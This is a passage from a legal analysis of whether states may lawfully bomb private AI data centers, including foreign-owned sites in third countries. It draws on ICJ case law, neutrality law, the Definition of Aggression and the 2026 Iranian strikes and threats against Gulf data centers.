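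El-Shifa is the closest precedent for a strike on a private site, but the United States bombed that factory after attacks on its embassies, and the dispute was over the factory's connection to the people behind those attacks. A state that bombed an AI developer in peacetime would have no earlier attack to respond to and, in most cases, could not show that the developer was connected to a government.

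### The duty to prevent harm

The striking state has a better reply, which does not depend on showing that the company acted for its government. A state can itself break international law by failing to stop private parties from doing serious harm to other countries.

In the classic case, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946. Britain could not prove who had laid them, but in 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Similarly, in the Bosnian case, the Court found that Serbia was not responsible for the killings at Srebrenica but had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent them.

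This is a duty of due diligence, meaning that a state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to succeed. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a German site on international law, the ICJ held in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the standard becomes stricter as the possible harm becomes more likely and more serious. A state also fails to meet it by ignoring plausible signs of a risk of serious or irreversible harm. If AI could kill a large part of humanity, as many researchers fear, a government that let companies build it without checks would seem to fall well short.

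*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the fullest case that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. It bases this duty on the right to life, which governments must protect from private threats as well as from their own agents, and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against grave or irreversible harm.

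No court has adopted this conclusion, and it faces several difficulties. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, so it is uncertain what the US government would owe people in China. According to Verfassungsblog, the ICJ also made clear that due diligence is a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation, not a separate obligation, so the striking state must first find an obligation that covers AI.

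The existing rules that might apply are weak. According to the United Nations, the International Law Commission began work in 1978 on harm from activities that international law does not prohibit. Its 2001 articles on preventing such harm cover only harm through an activity's physical consequences, so they fit a chemical plant on a river better than software. For cyberspace, Hickey and colleagues describe UN norms that states should not knowingly allow operations that damage other countries' critical infrastructure, but these norms are not binding.

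If the duty does exist, it affects the five kinds of developer in almost the opposite way from attribution. A government that cannot restrain a lab despite serious efforts has probably done what due diligence requires. A government that could easily restrain its companies but chooses not to is in a worse position. The United States could not plausibly claim to be powerless over an American developer, because its export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic withdraw its best models within days. China has even more influence over its companies, so it would find that claim even harder to make.

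A breach would not justify bombing. The injured state could demand that the other stop, seek compensation, or take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, meant to make the other state comply. The commission's articles do not allow force as a countermeasure, and self-defense would still require an armed attack. A striking state that was racing to build the same technology with no stronger safeguards would be breaking the same duty.

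The Corfu Channel case involved a milder form of self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent to collect the mines as evidence. Britain argued that it had acted to protect itself and to help bring the case to justice. The ICJ accepted Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances but ruled unanimously that the operation had violated Albanian sovereignty. It imposed no penalty on Britain beyond this ruling.

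## Which states are attacked when a foreign-owned data center is destroyed

A state that bombed a private AI data center would have trouble showing that it had acted in self-defense. Other governments would have to determine how they could lawfully respond. For example, an American company might own the building, the United Arab Emirates might have supplied the land, and hospitals in Kenya might keep their records there. All three countries would be harmed, but they would not have the same rights to respond.

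International law puts an affected state in one of three positions:

- An attacked state has suffered an armed attack. It may use force in self-defense and ask other states to help.
- An injured state has had one of its legal rights violated. It may demand that the violation stop, claim compensation and take countermeasures, but it may not use force.
- A merely harmed state has lost something, such as money or a service, that the striking state owed it no legal duty to protect. It may protest, and it may take unfriendly steps that are lawful anyway, such as cutting aid or expelling diplomats.

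The UN Charter does not define an armed attack, so lawyers usually start with the Definition of Aggression, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974. Its Article 3 lists acts of aggression, from invasion to sending armed bands across a border. The list is not exhaustive (Wilmshurst, *Definition of Aggression*), and lawyers dispute how much of it is customary law. *Article 51* (Nolte and Randelzhofer, 2012) says "armed attack" is slightly narrower than "aggression". Even so, most states accept the list as a guide.

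### The host state

The host state has the simplest claim to have been attacked. Article 3(b) of the United Nations definition of aggression lists bombardment "against the territory of another State", so it doesn't matter who owns the building. When the United States destroyed the El-Shifa factory, Sudan complained to the Security Council, although the factory's owner lived in Saudi Arabia.

The host state would still have to show that the strike was grave enough to count as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice judged gravity by an operation's scale and effects, but no court has set a minimum. A drone that broke a few windows would presumably not qualify, while the destruction of a building worth billions of dollars very probably would.

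If the strike fell short of an armed attack, the host state could lawfully shoot down the next drone over its own territory but not strike back across the border. Judge Bruno Simma of the ICJ argued in 2003 that a state may answer smaller attacks with limited force, but Nolte and Randelzhofer report that most states do not accept this.

### The argument that the home state was attacked too

The home state's strongest textual support is Article 3(d) of the UN Definition of Aggression, which covers attacks on another state's "land, sea or air forces, or marine and air fleets". Merchant ships and airliners are mostly privately owned and often far from home, so the definition accepts that an attack on private property abroad can be an attack on a state. Article 3(d) does not mention factories or offices abroad, but the home state could argue that the list is open-ended and that a modern economy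 depends on data centers much as an island depends on its ships.

Nolte and Randelzhofer think that attacks on an entire civilian fleet can amount to an armed attack because they threaten the state itself, and that the same should be true of continuous assaults on essential parts of a fleet. By that reasoning, a campaign against one country's data centers in several places would be much easier to call an armed attack than a single strike would be.

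Some lawyers extend the idea from ships to people. The British scholar Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that the Charter preserved an older and wider right of self-defense, which included protecting nationals abroad. *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States* (Wilmshurst, 2005), drawn up by a group of British experts for the think tank Chatham House, accepts that attacks on private citizens abroad may sometimes be armed attacks on their state.

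Governments have acted on this view several times. In 1976 Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe in Uganda to free hostages from a hijacked airliner, and the United States defended the raid in the Security Council, which did not condemn it. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after a bomb exploded in a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. In June 1993 it fired 23 cruise missiles at Iraq's intelligence headquarters in response to a plot to kill former president George H. W. Bush, by then a private citizen, during a visit to Kuwait. The United States invoked Article 51 for both the Libya and Iraq strikes.

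The General Assembly condemned the bombing of Libya by 79 votes to 28, but few members of the Security Council objected to the 1993 raid. Nolte and Randelzhofer think the raid was unlawful anyway, because the plot had failed more than two months earlier and no attack was under way.

### The argument that only the host state was attacked

The main authority against treating the home state as attacked is a case that the United States lost on this point. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker in Kuwaiti waters, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms. It attacked more platforms in April 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. The platforms belonged to Iran's national oil company, and Iran sued.

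The International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defense in *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003). It held that the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible for the incidents and had not done so. It then asked whether the incidents would have been an armed attack on the United States even if Iran had caused them all. One was the mining of the *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker owned by an American company. The Court wrote that the tanker, "whatever its ownership", was not flying an American flag, so hitting it was not in itself an attack on the United States.

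American policy at the time followed the same rule. Kuwait wanted protection for its tankers, so in 1987 the United States put eleven of them, including the *Sea Isle City*, under its own flag and sent warships to escort them. Neither government acted as though Washington's interest in Gulf oil gave it a right to defend Kuwaiti ships. An owner cannot reflag a building, which remains under the law of the country where it stands.

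The comparison with fleets is also imperfect, because a data center always stands in a country that can defend it and ask its allies for help. A ship on the high seas has no host state, so if its flag state could not defend it, perhaps nobody could.

Governments have rarely used force openly to protect a company's property abroad. The best-known attempt came after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company, whose largest shareholder was the British government, in July 1956. Britain and France sent in troops that autumn. British ministers said they were protecting British nationals and shipping, but the UN General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Nolte and Randelzhofer call the idea of a right to defend economic interests abroad "highly questionable".

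They report that most commentators also reject the claim that an attack on a state's nationals abroad is an attack on the state, because it does not threaten the state's security or existence. They say most states take the same view of attacks on embassies, though the United States treated al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of its embassies as an attack on itself. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three Chinese journalists, China called it a violation of its sovereignty and suspended military talks with the United States, but did not claim a right to use force.

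Ordinary workers' deaths abroad have drawn even milder responses. In January 2022 the Houthis attacked a fuel depot in Abu Dhabi and killed two Indians and a Pakistani. India and Pakistan condemned the attack, but neither said it had been the target.

The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers fit this pattern. Just Security identified the UAE and Bahrain as the countries Iran had drawn into an armed conflict by bombing them, though it did not address who could claim self-defense. Resolution 2817 likewise condemned Iran for attacking the host states.

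A wider rule would also be easy to abuse. Russia justified its 2008 invasion of Georgia partly as protecting its citizens in South Ossetia, most of whom it had recently given passports. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union concluded that most of them were not Russian nationals under international law. If states could also use force to protect their investments, the United States and China could claim a right to fight in almost any country.

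### What an AI strike would change

For a single strike, the safer statement of the law is that only the host state has been attacked. The company's home state would have one good reply, which rests on the attacker's aim. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court noted that the missile could not have been aimed at a particular ship and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American vessels. A preventive strike on a data center would be different, because the attacker would choose the building to stop an American company's AI project.

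The striking state might even support the home state's claim that it was attacked. To claim self-defense, the striking state would probably have to argue that the company's work was really the US government's. If it told the Security Council that it was defending itself against the United States, it could hardly claim that it had attacked only the Emirates.

I don't expect the ICJ to accept this reply on its own, because the Court required a victim to show that the attack was aimed at it, in addition to a link such as a ship's flag. But the reply would carry a lot of weight with an American president.

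### Helping the host state to fight

The home state does not need to be a victim itself if the host state invites it to help in collective self-defense. The rule that the victim must first declare itself attacked and ask for help comes from the Nicaragua case. The United States had argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court rejected that defense by twelve votes to three, partly because it found that El Salvador had asked for help too late and the other two had not asked at all.

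The same problem arose in the Gulf. The United States complained about Iranian attacks on many countries' ships but never claimed to be defending those countries, which the Court noted would have required a request from one of them.

A host state might well decline to ask the home state for military help. Its cities would be closer to the attacker's missiles than the home state's would, and it might prefer losing one building to becoming a battlefield. Saudi Arabia played down the attack on Abqaiq largely for this reason. If the Emirates did the same after a strike on an American-owned data center, the United States could use force lawfully only by showing that it was itself a victim. It would then matter a great deal whether an attack on a company abroad counts as an attack on its home state.

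A state that has been promised help in advance must still request it after an attack. In October 2025, after Israel bombed Doha, President Trump signed an order under which the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to U.S. peace and security. A large data center could count as critical infrastructure. Even with this promise, Qatar would have to declare itself attacked and ask for help.

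### Investors, lenders and customers

The leading case on foreign investors concerns Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Catalonia. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its Spanish business was sold off. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgians who, it said, owned 88 percent of the shares.

The International Court of Justice (1970) dismissed the claim. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, and when another state wrongs the company, only that state may bring a claim. The shareholders had lost money, but Spain had not infringed any right of their own. The Court said the same of creditors. It also rejected the broader argument that harming citizens' investments abroad harms the nation because those investments are part of its wealth. It replied that a country does not become the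 insurer of another state's wealth by admitting foreign investment.

A foreign company often owns a data center through a subsidiary registered in the host country. The subsidiary is then a local company and its parent is a shareholder. If the parent is American, the United States is in roughly the position Belgium was in in the Barcelona Traction case. On this reading, a strike on the data center might not even legally injure the United States, let alone count as an attack on it, unless the strike also killed American citizens or a treaty gave the United States more rights. Investment treaties often protect shareholders, but they mostly cover how the host state treats them and mainly affect who pays compensation.

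A government may decline to press a company's claim even when the claim is good. Canada pursued Barcelona Traction's case for several years and then stopped, for reasons it never fully explained. The Court held that whether to continue was entirely Canada's choice and that Belgium could not step in.

Customers are in a similar position to creditors. A bank in Mumbai has a contract with the cloud company, but the striking state owes the bank nothing under that contract. India would therefore normally be a harmed state, though there are two ways it could claim a stronger legal status.

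The Barcelona Traction judgment listed the ban on aggression among the obligations that a state owes to the international community as a whole. Every state has a legal interest in seeing such obligations met. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, any state, even one that lost nothing, may therefore demand that an aggressor stop and compensate the victims.

The other is to show that the strike "specially affected" the customer state, which under the articles makes it an injured state in its own right. The commission's example is pollution at sea that washes up on particular countries' beaches. A small country that permanently lost tax or hospital records it had moved to the site would have a respectable argument, but a country that only lost taxi booking for an afternoon would not.

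Some governments have tried to give their data more protection. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy. If someone bombed the premises, Estonia would have a strong claim to be injured but a weaker claim to have been attacked, since few states treat even the bombing of an embassy as an attack on the country it represents.

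A customer state might count as attacked in the full sense if the outage shut down its hospitals and killed hundreds of people. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a state could defend itself against an operation aimed at someone else if the effects on its own territory were grave enough. *Oil Platforms* suggests the opposite, because it considers what the attacker was aiming at. No government has tested the question.

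### A worked example in the Gulf

Suppose an American company runs a data center near Abu Dhabi through a subsidiary registered in the Emirates. An Emirati state fund paid 40 percent of the cost, and Japanese banks lent much of the rest. The customers include an Indian bank, a German carmaker and a group of Kenyan hospitals. A state at peace with all of these countries destroys the building without killing anyone.

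| State | Legal position | What it could lawfully do | What it would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Attacked | Use necessary and proportionate force, ask for help, seek compensation | Condemn the strike, go to the Security Council, ask Washington for air defenses |
| United States | Harmed, arguably injured; its claim to be attacked is weak | Join in if the Emirates ask; otherwise impose lawful sanctions | Call it an attack on America, impose sanctions, perhaps use force |
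| Japan | Harmed | Protest, impose lawful sanctions | Follow the American position in milder words |
| India, Germany | Harmed | Protest, demand that the striking state stop | Ask how soon service will return |
| Kenya | Harmed; injured if it lost vital records for good | Protest, and perhaps take countermeasures | Protest, but depend on others for any penalty |

The Emirati investment makes little legal difference, because the Emirates are already the victim as the host state. It matters more politically, because a government that has lost its own money will find it harder to dismiss the strike as a dispute between foreigners.

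Even the Emirates would have only a limited right to use force. Self-defense must be necessary, and once a strike is over with no sign of another, there is little to defend against. It must also be proportionate. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court thought that destroying two Iranian frigates and several platforms was out of proportion to one mine, which had damaged a warship without killing anyone. If the Emirates bombed a naval base some weeks after losing an empty building, the attack would be hard to distinguish from revenge.

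The gap between law and likely behavior is widest for the United States. Presidents struck Libya in 1986 and Iraq in 1993 on legal grounds that many lawyers rejected. After the Abqaiq attack, Trump could deny that America had been attacked, which a president could not easily do if the data center belonged to an American company. Whether the United States used force would probably depend more on who attacked than on where the company was registered. If the attacker were China or Russia, the United States would have strong reasons to stop at sanctions.

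### Whether more affected states means more condemnation

The record only partly supports the idea that a strike on a data center with customers in forty countries would cause a much bigger outcry than a strike on a reactor, which does most of its damage in one country. The raid on the Osirak reactor harmed few people outside Iraq, yet all fifteen members of the Security Council condemned it. By contrast, when Ukraine's drones cut off Yandex's services in several neighboring countries, Kazakhstan treated the outage as a technical problem.

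The best evidence that harming several states multiplies the response is the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The plane was Malaysian, and 196 of the 298 dead were Dutch. The Security Council unanimously condemned the act within four days. By the end of the month the European Union, which had so far mostly sanctioned individuals over Crimea, had restricted Russian state banks' access to its capital markets. The Netherlands has pursued Russia through international bodies ever since.

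But those countries were mourning their citizens, whereas most customers of a bombed data center would be angry about an outage and could move to another provider. Forty governments that each suffered a small loss may all issue statements, but none may be willing to accept the harm to itself from imposing a penalty. They would also have to consider their relations with the striking state, which might be their largest trading partner. I therefore expect more governments to complain than after a reactor strike, but most to lose interest sooner, unless the strike killed people or destroyed irreplaceable records.

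The owner's home state probably matters more than all the customers combined. Iraq, Syria and Iran owned the nuclear facilities they lost, and no powerful government had to treat the loss as its own. The United States shielded Israel from penalties after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. It would oppose a state that destroyed an American company's data center, and it could use its Security Council veto, its control over dollar payments and its navy.

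## Striking a rival's computing power in a third country

The chips used for a rival's AI project might be in a third country. Chinese engineers can train a model on servers in Malaysia, and American companies are building one of the world's largest AI sites in Abu Dhabi. A government that wanted to destroy those machines would have to bomb a country with which it may have no quarrel.

### Why the chips may be abroad

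Some AI developers rent computing power abroad because electricity is cheaper there. Others, mainly Chinese companies, have done so because they can't get the best chips at home. In 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in Southeast Asian data centers, using Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. At the time, the controls mostly restricted where companies could ship the chips and left foreign customers free to rent time on them.

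Armed forces rent computing power abroad too. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, according to Just Security. Microsoft cut off the unit's access in October 2025.

Some governments invite foreign companies to build data centers on their land. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for a campus in the United Arab Emirates that would draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an AI firm controlled by the Emirates' national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, has been under construction since last year. The Emirates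 agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for American chips.

Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models. An attacker trying to slow OpenAI would therefore also hit Emirati public services.

### Peacetime and war

In peacetime, bombing a data center in Malaysia to hurt a Chinese company would be a use of force against Malaysia, the host state. The UN Charter prohibits it whether or not the striking state has any complaint against the Malaysian government.

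If the striking state and its rival are already at war, the law of neutrality also applies. It governs relations between the states at war (belligerents) and those that stay out. Its main text for war on land is the Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable. In return, a neutral state must not let belligerents move troops or munitions across its land or recruit soldiers there. Under Article 10, a neutral state may resist violations by force without committing a hostile act.

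Foreign ownership does not seem to remove this protection. The Czech government has said that digital infrastructure in a neutral country is neutral whatever its owners' nationality, provided that the belligerents are not using it to wage war. *Neutrality*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center CCDCOE in Estonia, collects this and other governments' statements. Under the Czech position, an American company's data center in Malaysia would be neutral in a war between the United States and China as long as neither side used it for the war.

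The 1907 convention applies only if all the belligerents have joined it, and the Gulf states never signed (Kudrin 2026, *The U.S.-Iran War*). Many scholars nonetheless consider its main rules binding on all states as custom. Others doubt that neutrality is still compulsory, because the UN Charter's system of collective security may have replaced it or because states may have stopped observing it (Tang 2026, *Mandatory Neutrality Law*). According to Britain's military manual, the Charter has largely superseded the traditional law.

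The debate over whether neutrality law has lapsed gives little legal support to a state that wants to bomb a neutral country, because the UN Charter's ban on force would still protect the host.

Many hosts are not strictly neutral. *Gulf States and Iran* (Redaelli and Bultrini, 2026) describes a middle position called non-belligerency, in which a state helps one side without joining the war. Italy let American forces use its bases and airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and France, Germany and Italy have armed Ukraine since 2022 without becoming parties to that war. Redaelli and Bultrini argue that a country wronged by such help may demand compensation or take peaceful countermeasures, but may not use force.

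### A rule written for the telegraph

The drafters of the 1907 Hague Convention V had to account for communications networks that belligerents shared with everyone else. Under Article 8, a neutral state "is not called upon to forbid or restrict" belligerents' use of telegraph and telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a private company owns them.

Article 3 limits this freedom. A belligerent may not build a wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces, or use one that it built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public. Under Article 9, a neutral that restricts the service must treat both sides alike and make private companies do the same.

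The First World War tested these arrangements. Britain cut Germany's transatlantic cable at once, so neutral Sweden passed on German messages under its own code. When Britain found out, it protested and slowed all Swedish traffic. In 1916 President Woodrow Wilson let the German embassy send coded messages over an American cable. Britain was spying on that cable too, and in 1917 it deciphered a telegram in which Germany offered to help Mexico recover territory from the United States. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (Cordey and Kohler, 2021) covers this history in detail. Britain spied on and obstructed the neutrals' networks but did not bomb their telegraph offices.

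Warring states have been freer to destroy neutral property in enemy territory. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States cut a neutral British company's telegraph cables in Manila Bay, then under Spanish rule. An arbitral tribunal upheld the cutting in *Eastern Extension, Australasia and China Telegraph Company, Limited* (1923). The ruling suggests that where a data center stands matters more than who owns it.

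#### The case for including the cloud

A commercial cloud is much like a public telegraph network in that a private company owns it, anyone can pay to use it, and the host government does not know what most customers are doing. Austria has said that constantly knowing what foreign states do on its networks would require excessive monitoring and might violate human rights. The United States generally considers it lawful for belligerents to use publicly available communications infrastructure.

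A second reason is that Article 7 of the convention does not require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting weapons to a belligerent. It would be odd if the state could allow those exports but had to stop a company from renting a server to the same army.

#### The case against

Unlike a telegraph company, which only carries messages, a data center can be used to store an army's intelligence, select targets from it and train the targeting software. Several governments treat communication differently from other uses of digital infrastructure. France says a neutral state must prevent belligerents from using digital infrastructure on its territory but need not stop them from using its networks to communicate. Costa Rica takes nearly the same view but requires only reasonable efforts to prevent uses the neutral state knows or should know about.

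Renting out computing power is also less like exporting arms than it seems. An exported missile leaves the neutral country before anyone fires it, but rented computers run inside that country, so renting them out is more like hosting a military base.

The objectors have the better argument about military computing. An army that sends email through a neutral country is doing much what armies did by telegraph, which Article 8 covers, but the article's drafters did not have in mind an army running targeting software there. The point remains unsettled, however, and in 2021 Cordey and Kohler could find no publicly known case of states applying neutrality law in cyberspace.

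The dispute matters less for a private AI developer, because the duties that France and Costa Rica describe concern belligerent states. If a Chinese company trains a commercial model in Malaysia and its work does not count as the Chinese government's under the rules of attribution, Malaysia would have no duty under neutrality law to stop the training, even on the stricter view.

Treating both sides equally could be a bigger problem for some hosts. The Dutch government says a neutral state may not deny one belligerent access to its IT systems while granting it to the other. The Emirates have promised Washington to cut AI ties with Beijing, so they would find it hard to claim neutrality in a war between the United States and China. China could protest and demand the same access, but unequal treatment alone would not entitle it to strike the Emirates.

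### Iran's argument for striking the Gulf states

Iran changed its justification for attacking third countries as the 2026 war went on. On 28 February its ambassador told the Security Council that Iran would strike only American bases and assets outside the host states' control. He added that Iran would not target its neighbors' sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*.

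Within about a week, he was holding the hosts responsible. In a letter printed by the Iranian site Eghtesad Online, he invoked self-defense under Article 51 and cited Article 3(f) of the 1974 Definition of Aggression, under which a state commits aggression if it places territory at another state's disposal and lets that state use it to attack a third. He also cited an older principle that no state may let others use its land to cause damage abroad.

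In April Iran demanded compensation from Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and described their conduct as aggression (The National, *Iran demands reparations from Gulf states*, 2026). It also alleged that some of them had taken a direct part in attacks, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a government can hardly allow something it does not control.

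The Gulf states answered that they had promised Iran not to let anyone attack it from their territory. The Emirates said so publicly in January, Saudi Arabia told Iran the same about a month before the war, and Kuwait made a similar statement. The Bahraini newspaper site GDN Online reported that the Gulf states rejected Iran's use of Article 51 as an attempt to justify aggression in a joint letter to the UN. They also said the damage to civilian infrastructure showed that Iran was attacking them as states, not only as hosts to American forces. The Security Council sided with them in Resolution 2817.

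#### What Article 3(f) requires

To justify a strike on a host state this way, the striking state would need to show four things:

1. Its rival is committing aggression against it.
2. The host has placed territory at the rival's disposal.
3. The rival is using that territory for the aggression, with the host's permission.
4. The host's permission justifies using force on its territory.

The disagreements over Article 3(f) are about how it applies and whether it permits force. Few governments dispute its wording, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus.

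Iran had a good case on the first two points. Redaelli and Bultrini report that international legal opinion strongly rejected the American claim of self-defense, and the bases were clearly on land that the Gulf states had provided. The third point was contested. Redaelli and Bultrini concluded from the public evidence that the Gulf bases were forward hubs for the campaign, although the origin of each strike was not always clear. Marko Milanovic argued that the bases were largely not used to attack Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026). He also thought that Iran's strikes on them were neither necessary nor proportionate.

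On the fourth point, Redaelli and Bultrini argue that a host's permission alone is not an armed attack, so it does not expose the whole country to force. In their view, a defender may still strike a particular base if disabling it would seriously hinder an attack in progress, but strikes on other infrastructure in the host country are much harder to justify. Iran's argument might then support striking a runway at Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi that American forces use, but it would do little to justify the strikes on Amazon's data centers.

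The argument is weaker still for lawfully rented computing power. In peacetime it fails at the first step, because training an AI model is not aggression. A company that leases a hall of servers has also not received territory on behalf of its government. The striking state would have its strongest case in wartime, if enemy forces were using a data center in the host country to plan strikes in real time. Bombing the building might then hinder the attack about as much as bombing a command post would. Stopping a training run that might produce a useful model next year would not hinder the attack.

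### "Unwilling or unable"

A striking state could instead argue, under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, that it may use force on the host's territory because the host will not or cannot stop a threat there.

The idea partly comes from neutrality law. Kudrin quotes a Harvard research program's manual on air and missile warfare, which lets a belligerent use force to end a serious violation of neutrality if it has no other feasible and timely option. An American naval handbook similarly allows attacks on enemy forces in neutral waters when the neutral state cannot or will not keep them out.

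States now invoke the doctrine mostly against armed groups. The United States relied on it in September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent, and Canada, Australia and Turkey made similar arguments. Mexico and Brazil have objected to the doctrine at the UN, and the International Court of Justice has never endorsed it. In 2005 the Court rejected Uganda's claim to have acted in self-defense in Congo, because the rebels' attacks on Uganda were not attributable to the Congolese state.

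Even supporters of the doctrine normally expect evidence of an actual or imminent armed attack and a chance for the host state to act first. Iran once made such a case for strikes on armed groups in Iraq. Opinio Juris' *Iran's Strikes on the Kurdistan Region* (2026) describes an earlier Iranian letter that counted nine cross-border attacks in four months, cited years of complaints to Baghdad and said Iran had hit only the groups' headquarters and leaders. Iran did not make a comparable case for its 2026 campaign in Iraq.

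A state worried about a rival's AI would have no attacks to cite and would struggle to show that the host country was unable to act. A data center has a known operator, a power supply and a contract with each customer, so most governments could order the operator to close an account. Microsoft did this to Unit 8200 without a government order.

That leaves unwillingness, which here would mean refusing to shut down a lawful business because a foreign government demanded it. If that were enough to justify a strike, a powerful state could bomb any country that declined its requests. The argument would be stronger if the customer were using the machines to prepare a specific attack and the host country did nothing after seeing the evidence.

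The reaction to a strike on a friendly host country suggests that such a claim might be poorly received. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha. Qatar had hosted the group's political office for years with American agreement, partly so that mediators could talk to it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that if countries harboring terrorists did not expel them or put them on trial, Israel would act itself. All fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, agreed on a statement condemning the strike, though it did not name Israel. Less than three weeks later, Netanyahu apologized to Qatar's prime minister.

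Israel never apologized for bombing the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar. Its case for striking Hamas in Doha was also stronger than a country's case for striking a rival's data centers abroad would be, because Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel two years earlier. But Qatar is a rich mediator with a large American base, and a poorer country hosting the data centers might get less sympathy.

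### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Iran has repeatedly threatened the Emirati AI campus or sites like it. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". According to DataCentreNews UK, the threat was conditional on the United States attacking Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near the Al Dhafra base, which Iran had already attacked, though being nearby does not alone make the data center part of the base.

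In late November, Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated a threat he had made in October, telling CNN that Iran would target data centers that American companies were building in the region if President Trump resumed the war. He predicted an economic crisis worse than that of 1929 and said that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet". Stephen N R (2026) noted in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that Rezaei offered no evidence for this and that the United States is expected to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030.

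Rezaei's reasoning has a weaker legal basis than Iran's letters to the UN did. He wants to deter an American attack by threatening something valuable, and he did not claim that anyone was attacking Iran from these buildings. Neither Article 3(f) nor the "unwilling or unable" doctrine allows a state to bomb a neighbor for deterrence.

The Emirates seem to take the threat seriously. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the government was revising its plan for a single campus of 10 square miles and would probably build a network of sites around the country instead, some of them underground. Officials have discussed air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with some added protection. G42 said the work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details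 under review.

Moving military data to separate sites would also help the Emirates legally. An attacker would find it harder to describe the commercial buildings as military targets, and other governments would have a simpler case for condemning a strike on them.

### Reactors stood at home

The nuclear facilities bombed from Iraq's Osirak reactor to Iran's sites all stood in the state that owned them, so other governments had to judge a dispute between the striking state and the owner of the program it feared. If a state strikes a rival's chips in a third country, other governments will also see harm to a country that was not part of the dispute.

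The wartime attacks on Norway's Vemork heavy water plant are only a partial exception, because Germany had occupied the country and the Norwegian government could not stop the plant from supplying the Germans.

Another nuclear case is closer to rented computing power. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion toward a multinational uranium enrichment plant in France and bought a share that entitled it to a tenth of the output. After Iran's 1979 revolution the two governments fell out, and Iran never received the uranium. France controlled the plant, so it could withhold the uranium without using force. A government hosting a rival's AI project has similar control over the electricity and the building, and a state that attacked without first asking the host to use that control would find the strike hard to justify.

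## No treaty to breach and no inspectors' finding

Before a government could press a host country to shut down a rival's AI project, it would need to say what rule the project had broken. A government worried about a nuclear program can usually name one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA's safeguards have done four jobs in the arguments over strikes on nuclear facilities:

- They create a duty that a state can breach, by refusing inspections or building a weapon.
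- They produce evidence that doesn't come from the attacker, because IAEA staff visit the sites and report what they find.
- They provide a forum to use before force. The IAEA's Board can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can demand changes and impose sanctions.
- They protect inspected sites, because governments that rely on inspections have a reason to object when someone bombs a place that inspectors visit.

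AI training has no equivalent of any of these. Some of the gaps would hurt the striking state and others would hurt its victim.

### Osirak and a clean record

The inspections helped Iraq in 1981, when the UN Security Council noted its clean record, called Israel's raid a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, and recognized every state's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Nonproliferation researcher Ludovica Castelli writes in *Echoes of the Past* (2025) that the prevailing view at the time was that a state outside the treaty had attacked the peaceful facilities of a member that was fully complying with its safeguards agreement.

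Iraq's clean inspection record was weaker proof than the Council's wording implied. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, much of it begun after the raid. But in 1981 Israel had only its own intelligence to counter the inspectors' reports, and no Council member accepted it as justification for the raid.

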